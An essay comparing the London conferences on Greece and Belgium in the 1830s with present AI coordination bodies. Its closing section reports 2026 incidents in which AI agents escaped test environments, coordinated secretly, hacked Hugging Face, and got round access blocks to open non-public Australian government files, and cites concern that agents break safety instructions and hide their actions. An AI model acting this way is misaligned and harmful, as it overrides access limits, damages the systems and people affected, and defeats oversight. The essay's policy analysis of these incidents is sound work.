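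Russia's restraint is harder to explain by fear alone than that of any other power. In 1816 it had 800,000 soldiers, more than three times as many as any other power. Around 1831 Nicholas wrote in a private memorandum that Russia's frontiers were "sufficient for her" and that it had nothing to fear from Europe. Two years later an Egyptian army threatened Constantinople, the sultan asked for help, and Russian troops spent half a year on the Bosphorus. They left two days after the sultan signed an alliance with Russia. General Paskevich had warned that if Russia went in alone, it would have all Europe as enemies. But Nicholas also asked another general what he would gain from conquering Turkey, when Poland was already enough for him. Russia behaved much as it had in 1829, although no London conference dealt with this crisis.

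Rendall's account explains why no government planned a great-power war, but it does less to explain why none started by accident. In August 1831 neither Louis Philippe nor Grey wanted to fight, yet Palmerston thought a general war might be only days away.

### Somebody would always object

Slantchev looks for the answer in the map that the victors drew in 1815. His model works in five steps:

1. No court or police force stands above states, so a promise to respect a border is believable only if keeping it pays better than breaking it.
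2. The strongest states will keep the promise if the settlement already gives them about as much as they could win by fighting. In 1815 Russia got most of Poland, and Britain kept the naval bases it wanted.
3. A weaker state that wants more will keep the promise if it expects resistance. That resistance is believable only from states whose own interests the change would damage, and they must be strong enough to make the attempt costly.
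4. The victors drew the borders so that any large gain would damage several states. If France took Belgium, for example, it would threaten both the British coast and Prussia's new lands on the Rhine.
5. Some coalition would therefore always have a reason to form against a challenger, though its members would differ from case to case. Nobody had to promise in advance to join.

Slantchev refuses to call the Concert a system of collective security, in which every member must resist every attack. He quotes a British memorandum of 1818, under which other states could respond to a breach of the treaties "either separately or collectively" but were not obliged to.

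If the model is right, a dissatisfied state should make small probes and retreat when it meets resistance, and the powers should be able to accept a change that leaves the same coalitions in place. Much of the Belgian record fits this pattern. Talleyrand asked for land in January 1831 and dropped the request. In August French ministers asked for compensation and got the demolition of a few fortresses. The other powers could accept Belgian independence because a neutral Belgium would keep France away from the Channel coast, as the union of 1815 had.

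In 1831 French ministers tried to win concessions before their army left Belgium, and in 1832 three of the other four powers had given France no mandate. Slantchev, who notes the 1831 attempt himself, therefore goes too far when he writes that France carried out the other powers' mandate "to the letter" in Belgium, as it had when it sent an army into Spain in 1823.

Slantchev's model fits Greece much less well. The territorial settlement did not cover the Ottoman lands, and Slantchev admits that if Russia acted there, the other powers could do little beyond limiting the damage. He explains Russia's moderation by its satisfaction with the European system and its wish to preserve it. That may be true, but then the threat of a blocking coalition, the most original part of the model, does not explain Russia's moderation in Greece. He also says that a Russian attempt to change the territorial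 settlement would be evidence against his model. Russia's annexation of the mouths of the Danube in 1829 would be such evidence if the land had not been Ottoman and therefore outside the settlement.

Slantchev distinguishes his model from the old balance of power, since no continental coalition could have matched Britain and Russia together. Rendall finds this odd, because the balance of power is restraining any challenger who fears a blocking coalition. Rendall seems right, at least for France and Prussia.

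The conferences have a modest role in Slantchev's model. He calls such meetings coordination devices that helped states find a solution and a way to carry it out. In 1830 the powers might have accepted any of several borders for Belgium, but each had to know which one the others would support.

### Shared rules, and joining a rival to hold it back

The historian Paul Schroeder, the best-known admirer of the system of 1815, thought that its makers had learned from the wars against Napoleon to see the purpose of politics differently and give up the predatory habits of the eighteenth century. Slantchev quotes him as saying that stability rested on a "mutual consensus on norms and rules, respect for law" and a balance of rights and satisfactions among the states.

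Slantchev's main objection is that Schroeder infers the new attitudes from the peaceful behaviour they are supposed to explain. He also asks why statesmen went back to war so readily in the 1850s if their attitudes had really changed. Schroeder could answer that people forget lessons, and that most of those who had learned this one were dead by then. But that would still not be independent evidence of the new attitudes. The best evidence would be a case in which a government could safely have taken something but held back because a shared rule forbade it. No episode in the Greek or Belgian negotiations quite meets that standard. Russia's concession on Greece in February 1830 comes closest, but Russia gave up little.

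The evidence is better for what scholars in this debate call "grouping", which means joining a rival to restrain it. Britain did this to Russia in 1826. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* describes Palmerston's treatment of France as "limiting through cooperation" and says it became typical of his whole time at the Foreign Office. Russia tried grouping too. According to Rendall, Nesselrode told the tsar in April 1831 that Russia had joined the conference on Belgium to keep Britain in the alliance and to make the French less dangerous by involving them. Russia had few alternatives at the time, so he may have been presenting a necessity as a strategy.

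Powers can act as a group without sharing a rule of conduct. Rendall agrees with Schroeder that Russia had to act through its allies over Belgium, but says it did so because it needed them against France. Most of the governments at the conferences on Greece and Belgium joined purely out of distrust.

### Kagan's objection from the Greek case

Admirers of the Concert of Europe had treated it as the model of a security institution that worked. Korina Kagan challenged that view in a 1998 article, which found mostly power politics in the Greek case.

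The later history of the Greek conference gives her argument considerable support. Russia, one of its three members, went to war on its own and took territory. France, another member, offered to help partition the Ottoman Empire while still officially mediating. Britain changed its mind about the size and status of Greece largely according to how much influence it expected Russia to have there.

One reply is that Greece is an unfair test of the Concert, since the Ottoman Empire lay outside the settlement. Tsar Alexander said so in an 1821 protest that Slantchev quotes. The point is fair, but anyone who excuses the Concert's failures over Greece for this reason cannot also count the kingdom of 1832 among its successes.

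Schroeder would reply by citing Alexander's conduct in 1821 and 1822. The tsar had a good pretext for war with the sultan and would probably have won, but he held back to preserve the unity of the great powers. According to Lindley, Schroeder thought this the simplest example of a state giving up material gains for a moral principle. Lindley agrees that the tsar's loyalty to the alliance made a difference, but adds that Metternich worked on that loyalty by sending Alexander slanted and exaggerated police reports about the spread of revolution. This makes the episode a doubtful example of shared norms. It also happened five years before the London conference on Greece, so it is not evidence of what that conference achieved.

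Lindley's own answer to Kagan is more persuasive. He accepts that the powers behaved selfishly but argues that an institution can still be useful to selfish states. Kagan's evidence is strong against the claim that common rules governed the powers in Greece, but it does not show that their meetings made no difference.

### What the envoys gained by meeting

For Lindley, the benefit of meeting together is information. Five governments that can talk only in pairs need ten meetings before each has spoken to every other. Five envoys in one room can do it in an afternoon, check one another's stories, and form smaller groups afterward. Lindley says the great powers had no such forum for managing a crisis in peacetime before 1815. For comparison, he uses the first partition of Poland in 1772, which they handled through slow bilateral diplomacy.

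Lindley found little evidence that better information calmed people down. Meetings mostly helped governments threaten each other more clearly. Tension often rose as each side learned how far apart their positions were, and fell when one side saw that it would have to give way.

Lindley's evidence on Belgium is weaker than his theory, as he admits. He identifies two turning points, the French withdrawal in September 1831 and the British–French decision to use force in October 1832. In the first, Lord Granville, the British ambassador in Paris, led the effort to persuade the French, with support from the Austrian, Prussian and Russian ambassadors there. In the second, the Prussians told the French, again in Paris, that they would not oppose action against the Dutch, and this news was crucial. Lindley concludes that the London conference was helpful in 1832 but perhaps not crucial. His study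 covers Greece only up to 1822, so it does not test the London conference on Greece.

The information mattered a great deal in 1832, however it travelled. The historian Omond, whom Lindley quotes, described how a war might have spread. If Britain and France did nothing, the Belgians might attack the Dutch garrison. Prussia, with one corps at Aix-la-Chapelle and another in reserve on the Rhine, would come to the aid of the Dutch. France would then fight Prussia, and the war would draw in Austria, the other German states, Russia and Britain. Each step depended on a government misjudging another's intentions, and by October the British and French were better informed about those intentions.

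A forum can also make promises harder to break, because a government that breaks one disappoints everyone who heard it. This seems to have helped in August 1831, when Louis Philippe cited the terms of his own promise to justify his army's stay in Belgium, and so had little argument for keeping it there once the Belgians were safe.

Other promises had less effect. France was considering a partition of Belgium within days of promising to seek no gains, and William attacked in August 1831 although the powers regarded the armistice as a commitment to all five of them. A promise's effect may have depended on what the ruler who made it needed from the others. Louis Philippe's new dynasty needed British goodwill, but by the summer of 1831 William thought the conference had cheated him and had little to gain from its good opinion. Most of these promises were also secret at first, so governments were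 accountable for them only to each other. In France, the public often wanted the government to break its promise.

### Good luck and bad

Cholera and the Polish rising do little to explain why the powers avoided a general war in 1830, although they are often cited as lucky accidents. Rendall notes that Russia kept mobilising through the epidemic, and Prussia had refused to send troops well before the Poles rebelled.

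The Polish war mattered more in 1831. It tied down the Russian army from February to September, including during the French march into Belgium, so the tsar, the ruler who most wanted to fight for William, had no troops to spare. But Russia was also one of the powers that France had to fear, and Lindley observes that Russian threats became credible again as the Poles came closer to defeat. The rising therefore made a Russian war on William's behalf less likely but a war started by France more likely, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

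Louis Philippe's caution also helped prevent a general war. The French public might well have supported a bolder king. In 1840 his prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, was prepared to risk a war over Syria, and the king forced him out. Frederick William of Prussia hated war as well, so by luck Belgium had a cautious king on either side.

The powers also had bad luck at Navarino, where their admirals blundered into a battle that none of the governments had ordered. The battle led to a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, but Britain and Russia still did not fight each other, which is hard to explain if luck was the main reason they stayed at peace. More likely, the governments could survive some accidents, though perhaps not any number of them, because they wanted to avoid fighting each other.

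### Algeria and the Dutch East Indies

France captured Algiers in July 1830, three weeks before the revolution in Paris. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* argues that this and other colonial ventures helped to keep the peace in Europe. Colonies raised a state's rank among the powers, so a government that could not expand in Europe could look for prestige elsewhere. Metternich and Palmerston both saw an advantage in letting France fight in Algeria, because it gave French aggression another outlet and soldiers in North Africa could not easily march to the Rhine. The French government had inherited a promise to hold a conference on Algiers, but it dropped the idea in October 1830, when Belgium had become more urgent, and the other powers let France stay.

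The timing is a problem for this argument. The Palmerston letter cited in the article dates from April 1836, after the danger over Belgium had passed. France's main wars in the Algerian interior also came later, and Algeria had only 3,483 European settlers in 1833. Algeria may well have absorbed French ambitions by the end of the decade, but it can hardly have absorbed many in the summer of 1831.

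The article's evidence shows that colonial wars also helped to start the revolts in Paris and Brussels. Because so many French soldiers were in Algiers, the commander in Paris had only 8,000 men to face the crowds instead of the 18,000 he expected. The Dutch needed officers and guns in Brussels that they had sent to the Indies. But the shortage of soldiers also made France less able to fight over Belgium that autumn, and so less likely to invade.

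The evidence from the Dutch East Indies is more direct. When the Dutch authorities in Batavia, the colonial capital, received orders to detain British ships during the blockade of 1832–33, they warned the merchants well in advance and suggested that they move their ships to another port. Vice-Admiral Gore, the British commander in the region, told the governor-general, van den Bosch, that the blockade was a local measure and would not extend to the colonies. Van den Bosch agreed to keep the quarrel out of those seas. The two men were following common sense as well as any international system, since the Dutch were already at war in Sumatra, but their agreement removed one way the conflict could have spread.

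There is stronger evidence that peace in Europe helped to pay for colonial expansion than that expansion secured the peace. The article mostly describes how the powers had money and soldiers for conquest overseas because they did not fight each other in Europe. After losing Belgium, William introduced a system of forced crop production in Java that helped to fill the Dutch treasury. By one estimate, as many as 850,000 people in Algeria died in the fighting and famines between 1830 and 1875.

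### Poland in 1831

The Greek and Belgian revolts both went to a conference in London and both produced a new state, and no two great powers fought each other. The conferences look most impressive if one considers only the crises that reached London. The obvious comparison is the Polish revolt, which did not go to a conference.

The Kingdom of Poland, like the Kingdom of the Netherlands, was part of the settlement of 1815. Its people rose against a foreign king three months after the Belgians did, but no conference met to hear them. The Poles quarrelled over whether to make terms with Tsar Nicholas and whether to abolish serfdom, and by September 1831 Russia had beaten them. Nicholas abolished what remained of their self-government, and many Poles went into exile.

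This crisis was also contained by the narrow definition used for Greece and Belgium, because no other great power joined in. The absence of a general war therefore does not by itself show that a conference worked. France and Austria also avoided a war over Italy in 1831 without needing the London envoys, even though Austria sent troops into Parma and Modena against French wishes. Slantchev describes the intervention as an embarrassing defeat for Louis Philippe, who accepted it.

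However, this comparison could be unfair to the conferences. The Greek and Belgian revolts went to London because several powers had conflicting interests and none could safely impose its own solution. Russia could impose its own in Poland. Austria and Prussia also held Polish land and had strong reasons to want the rising to fail, while Britain and France had no easy way to reach Warsaw. In Slantchev's terms, no coalition had both the motive and the strength to object. If conferences took on the more dangerous crises, a record equal to that of the other crises would be to their credit, but four or five cases are too few to measure this.

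The Belgians had to argue with five governments whose interests differed, and they won a state, whereas the Poles faced only Russia, which did not need to bargain with them or anyone else. This difference mattered to the people concerned, but *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* blurs it by listing the Russian campaign among the interventions by which the powers upheld the order of Europe.

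### Decisions the conferences made, and decisions they wrote down

The protocols often recorded what an army or a government had already settled, even though they read as if the envoys had decided everything in them. By 20 December 1830 the Belgians held most of their country and no power was willing to retake it for William, so the declaration of that day acknowledged what had already happened. A Russian army made the sultan accept the frontier of March 1829. France decided to march into Belgium in August 1831 before the envoys approved it.

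Once the envoys had accepted Belgian independence in writing, Austria, Prussia and Russia could not easily reopen the question when the Russian army was free again. The envoys also approved the French march into Belgium, so Prussia had formally agreed to an action it might otherwise have had to answer.

Other results probably depended on the meetings. Belgian neutrality is the clearest example. Each government accepted it for a different reason, and the five could have agreed on it by letter, but probably not within three months. Russia also made its statement on Greece in February 1830 because the British and French members asked Lieven a direct question in person.

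None of the five great powers was determined to fight another, so the conferences probably did not stop any government that was set on war. They may have prevented a war that nobody wanted, most plausibly in August 1831, but even then British threats and the ambassadors in Paris did much to keep the peace.

The conferences had a stronger influence on what kind of peace it was. The great powers of the eighteenth century had often settled their differences by dividing a weaker country among themselves, as they did with Poland. Belgium could have been partitioned too, and the idea came up several times in 1831. This need not have caused a war if the powers had agreed on the shares. But a partition needed quiet bargaining between two or three governments, and in London the ambassadors of all five powers were watching one another and had signed a promise to take nothing.

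## What the record suggests for AI coordination bodies with little permanent staff

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks without a person directing each step, escaped the environments where the American company OpenAI was testing them and broke into another company's systems. The incident gave governments a reason to use the several AI coordination bodies they already had, which were forums with little or no permanent staff and no enforcement power of their own.

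The London conferences had no staff or enforcement powers either. Some commentators have compared AI diplomacy with the Concert of Europe in general terms, but no writer on AI draws the detailed parallels with Greece and Belgium. Those parallels are inferences from the events.

### The summits, the institutes and the UN panel

The AI summits are the best known of these bodies. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no permanent staff. Each host government chooses the date, the guests and the agenda, and its own officials do the work. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration on the dangers of the most capable systems. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

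Britain had wanted a lasting series of summits on AI safety. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that this failed because too few other participants shared the British concern, and the French hosts then dropped the subject. The meetings continued, but their titles changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The London conferences avoided this problem because they had the same host throughout and each dealt with one question.

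The second body is a network of national institutes that test advanced AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British member, the AI Security Institute, lists institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a research conference that many of their specialists would have attended anyway. They compared methods for testing agents and completed their first guide to good practice. The institutes' own employees do the network's work. Its subject is closer to that of the Rhine commission, with its technical rules for river traffic, than to that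 of a meeting of ambassadors.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more permanent support than either of the others. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN office coordinates its secretariat, which includes staff from the UN agencies for telecommunications and for education and culture. The secretariat handles logistics and administration but does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review the findings. The panel may not recommend particular policies and does not cover military uses of AI. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments were due in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum the panel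 is supposed to inform (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### Where governments went after the incidents

The July agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An earlier breach remained secret until the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York on 23 September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had run into blocks on an Australian government service, looked for other ways in, and opened non-public files.

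The UN panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had lapsed, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

Two days later the UN Security Council held a meeting of ministers, called by France as that month's president. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair. The meeting was a briefing, and the governments mostly restated their positions. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned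 that such discussions must not "drift toward global governance". According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments.

The most concrete agreement came from two governments. After a summit in Washington that same week, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks due in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article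 in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as set for that month.

No AI summit took place in those months, and the institutes' network deals with testing methods, so governments took the incidents to the Security Council, which has the UN bureaucracy behind it, and to a meeting of two presidents. The powers of 1830 also used existing arrangements, since their ambassadors were in London and three of them were already meeting on Greece.

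| | London conference on Belgium | AI summits | Institutes' network | UN panel | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First sitting ten weeks after the revolt began, then about three protocols a month | One every six to twelve months | Met in July 2026 alongside a research conference | First brief about two months after the Hugging Face breach | Agreed about two months after the breach |
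| Authority to commit governments | Envoys signed, subject to ratification | Declarations without legal force | Technical guidance only | None | The two leaders agreed to it, but each side published its own text |
| Enforcement | Members' own armies and fleets | None | None | None | None announced |
| Can it see a breach? | Usually, if troops moved | No | Institutes can test models that firms let them test | It assesses incidents afterwards | Each side relies on the other's warnings |
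| Who is absent? | The Belgians and, often, the Dutch | Whoever the host leaves out | China and Russia, among others | Governments, since members serve as individuals | Every other state, and the firms |

### Meeting quickly, and meeting again

The London conference on Belgium opened ten weeks after the revolt began, which was not especially quick. The Security Council took about as long to begin discussing the Hugging Face breach.

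The envoys signed eleven protocols in their first eleven weeks because they all lived in London, whereas ministers who fly in for a summit soon go home. AI coordination bodies could copy this at little cost, since it requires no secretariat, only officials with authority who stay in the same city.

The American foreign-policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed something similar for world politics in general in 2021. In Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, they complain that G7 and G20 summits are occasional and spend too long haggling over communiqués. They want a "global concert" of China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, each with a senior permanent representative at a standing headquarters. Leaders would meet regularly and in emergencies. The article mentions no secretariat, but the proposal still goes well beyond a series of summits.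 So the best-known modern proposal for a concert does not support the idea that great powers can manage with occasional meetings and no standing presence.

Haass and Kupchan would also leave operational oversight to the UN and other existing bodies, because their concert would be only for consultation. The London envoys had no such bodies to hand work to, so they supervised the armistice less effectively. An AI body that had to collect incident reports or follow up on promised repairs would have the same trouble.

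In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact between the two governments before they need it. The Belgian record gives this some support. The envoys had been meeting for nine months when a French army marched into Belgium in August 1831, and they approved the army's task after fourteen hours of discussion.

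### Authority, and what happens after a refusal

The envoys in London could sign for their governments. A government could still disown the result, as the tsar nearly did with the treaty of November 1831, but its signature gave the others a commitment they could hold it to. Neither the UN panel nor the institutes' network can produce such a commitment. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes those two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all.

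The US–China channel has the backing of both leaders, which makes it the closest of these arrangements to a London protocol. But the two governments published separate texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House version covers "SI incidents", because President Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence", while the Chinese version covers "AI incidents". The wording is otherwise very close, and the two governments presumably mean the same thing. But if they later disagree about whether an event should have led to a warning, they will have no single published sentence to refer to. In August 1831 the French and British governments had one, which helped them narrow their dispute to whether the French army had finished its task.

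The signatories of the 1827 treaty on Greece had not agreed on what to do if the sultan resisted, and the result was the battle of Navarino. The US–China channel seems to have a similar gap. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. If the Chinese government received such a warning about an American AI agent that was still running, it would want to know whether it may block the agent itself, whether the American government will order the company to shut it down, and how long to wait. If nobody has settled these questions beforehand, engineers and local officials will decide them under pressure.

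It may be too early to demand such detail. Vague wording probably made the 1827 treaty possible, and a channel with no agreed procedure is better than no channel. But the governments then had about three months to give their admirals clear orders, and they did not use the time well.

### Enforcement

None of the AI bodies has any means of enforcement. The conferences had none of their own either, but their members used force on their behalf. In 1832 a French army with a limited task took the citadel of Antwerp, after Britain and France had agreed on when the army would leave.

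AI bodies could borrow enforcement in much the same way, since governments can regulate the companies on their own territory. Leicht thinks the United States therefore has little need of treaties, because it could make most of the changes it might want in how companies build or release AI through its own laws. A coordination body would then only have to get several governments to impose similar rules at about the same time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed roughly this to the Security Council. Under his proposal, each government would write standards into its own law, and governments would agree internationally on what counts as good evidence, safeguards and oversight.

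A conference of this kind fails if one of the strongest states refuses to go along. The powers at the London conferences used force against the sultan and the Dutch king, who were both much weaker than they were, but never against one of their own members. When Russia went to war in 1828, Britain and France could only stay in the conference and hope to influence the peace. The threats that helped get the French army out of Belgium worked because Louis Philippe expected to lose a general war. It is hard to see what comparable threat anyone could make to the United States or China over an AI model it was training, and making one might be more dangerous than the model.

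### Seeing a breach

Bodies with little permanent staff depend on their members noticing when someone breaks a promise. In 1831 people in Belgium could see whether a French army was still there. AI progress is much harder to see. A company can train a more capable system in a data centre that looks the same from outside, and an AI agent can enter a foreign database without the owner knowing.

White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the agent got into the portal on 18 June and that the government department learned of it from an email on 10 September, twelve weeks later. By comparison, news of the battle of Navarino took about three weeks to reach London by sea. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI may have known earlier, in which case outsiders depended on its willingness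 to tell them, or it may have been unable to see what its own agent had done.

The contrast with 1831 can be overstated. The envoys in London waited a month to learn whether the roads to Maastricht were open, and they had to guess at French intentions all year. But once someone rode to the fortress, they could tell whether the roads were open.

There is no such plain answer to whether an AI system is safe. The commentator Karpf makes this the main objection to informal coordination on AI in *The Mythos Deferral*. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic put off deploying a model called Claude Mythos, and regulators in several countries thanked it. Karpf combines their statements into an imaginary letter and calls the arrangement a reinvention of the Concert. Karpf argues that informal agreements on the ozone layer and on banking worked because the parties had something to measure, such as parts per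 billion of a gas or a bank's capital ratio. No equivalent number shows that a model is safe enough for European banks. The regulators could not test the model properly, so in effect they endorsed the company's own judgment.

Karpf is wrong to describe the Concert as working without a binding treaty, since it existed to maintain the treaties of 1815 and added several more. But the point about measurement fits the London record well. The envoys did best with terms that anyone could check, such as an army's withdrawal or a yearly payment. Their general promises to seek no exclusive influence led to much more argument.

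Incidents may be easier to agree on than capabilities. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for systems that would let states test advanced models and verify compliance (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Bengio's request is more modest. An intrusion has a victim, a date and usually some trace in a computer's records, so it is a little more like troops crossing a border than a model's capabilities are. But incident reporting only covers what has already gone wrong.

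To learn more, governments need access to the companies. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every leading AI company to take in independent evaluators. The signatories want evaluators who are not owned by the companies, whose pay does not depend on their findings, and who have full editorial control. Several company heads had already called for something similar. The signatories still had to ask the companies to let evaluators in, whereas a foreign ambassador in 1831 needed nobody's permission to count French regiments.

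### Who is missing

Because the London conferences left out the people whose country they were dividing, the Belgians and the Dutch king refused the result in turn. The US–China channel has the same weakness, since Australia would have no part in it even though an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. The institutes' network has the reverse problem, since it includes Kenya and Singapore but not the second strongest AI power.

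The AI companies' position has no good parallel in the 1830s. They belong to none of the intergovernmental bodies, but they know more about their systems than the members do. The Belgians were shut out of the conference and knew little of what it was doing, while the chief executives spoke to the Security Council in person, and the governments there depended on what the executives chose to reveal. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that similar incidents had happened earlier at other leading AI companies and asked developers to be more open about them.

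Karpf expects informal coordination to fail when a company or government appears, perhaps in China or the Gulf, that does not care about earning others' gratitude. Such a party does not have to end the coordination, though. William I held out against the conference for more than seven years, and the five powers still kept the peace with each other. They could wait because the unsigned border treaty was not becoming more dangerous each month, but a company developing more capable agents outside any agreement might be.

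### Can a better forum help if interests conflict?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the main players' interests are too far apart for "better-designed summits" to bring them together. According to the paper, the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through treaties, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models and training. Smaller states worry more about getting access to AI than about controlling it, and private investment far exceeds what governments can spend. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

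The London conferences suggest that distrust between the United States and China is not enough to make a forum useless, and that it may even be a reason to have one. Their members also had conflicting interests, and most joined out of distrust.

But the five powers all knew what they wanted to avoid, because a general war had ended only fifteen years before. That common ground is missing, or at least weaker, in AI. Leicht doubts that governments have any comparable shared understanding of AI, and points out that an agreement based on this year's worries may look irrelevant by the time anyone signs it. Awareness has grown since then. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. But the American and Chinese speeches at the Council showed that governments can mention a danger without agreeing on it.

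The other difference is probably more important. Most of the five powers were content with what they had, so they gave up little by keeping a promise to take nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as competing for a lead that the loser might never make up. In such a race, a government that keeps its promise while its rival secretly breaks it could lose a great deal. France, the least satisfied power of 1831, was soon tempted to break its promise. If both leading AI powers are more like France than like Prussia, the London precedent is a poor guide to their behaviour.

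The incidents of 2026 came months after the Chatham House paper and were an early, imperfect test of its prediction. They led to a Security Council briefing and a bilateral channel within about two months of the Hugging Face breach. The channel is similar to the diplomatic back-channels, like the Cold War hotlines, that were among the paper's recommendations. No binding rules followed. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that incidents involving a hacked company and some health statistics are not the kind of disaster they had in mind.

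Wilkinson and colleagues agree with Leicht that the bodies should, in the meantime, prepare narrow agreements that leaders could adopt quickly in an emergency. The Greek conference shows the risk of not preparing. When Leopold gave up the throne in 1830, its members had no second candidate ready. Wilkinson and colleagues also want the national AI institutes to have formal duties in a crisis and enough funding to carry them out. That would take the institutes well beyond writing guides to good practice, and their governments would have to decide in advance what testers may do if they find something alarming outside working hours.
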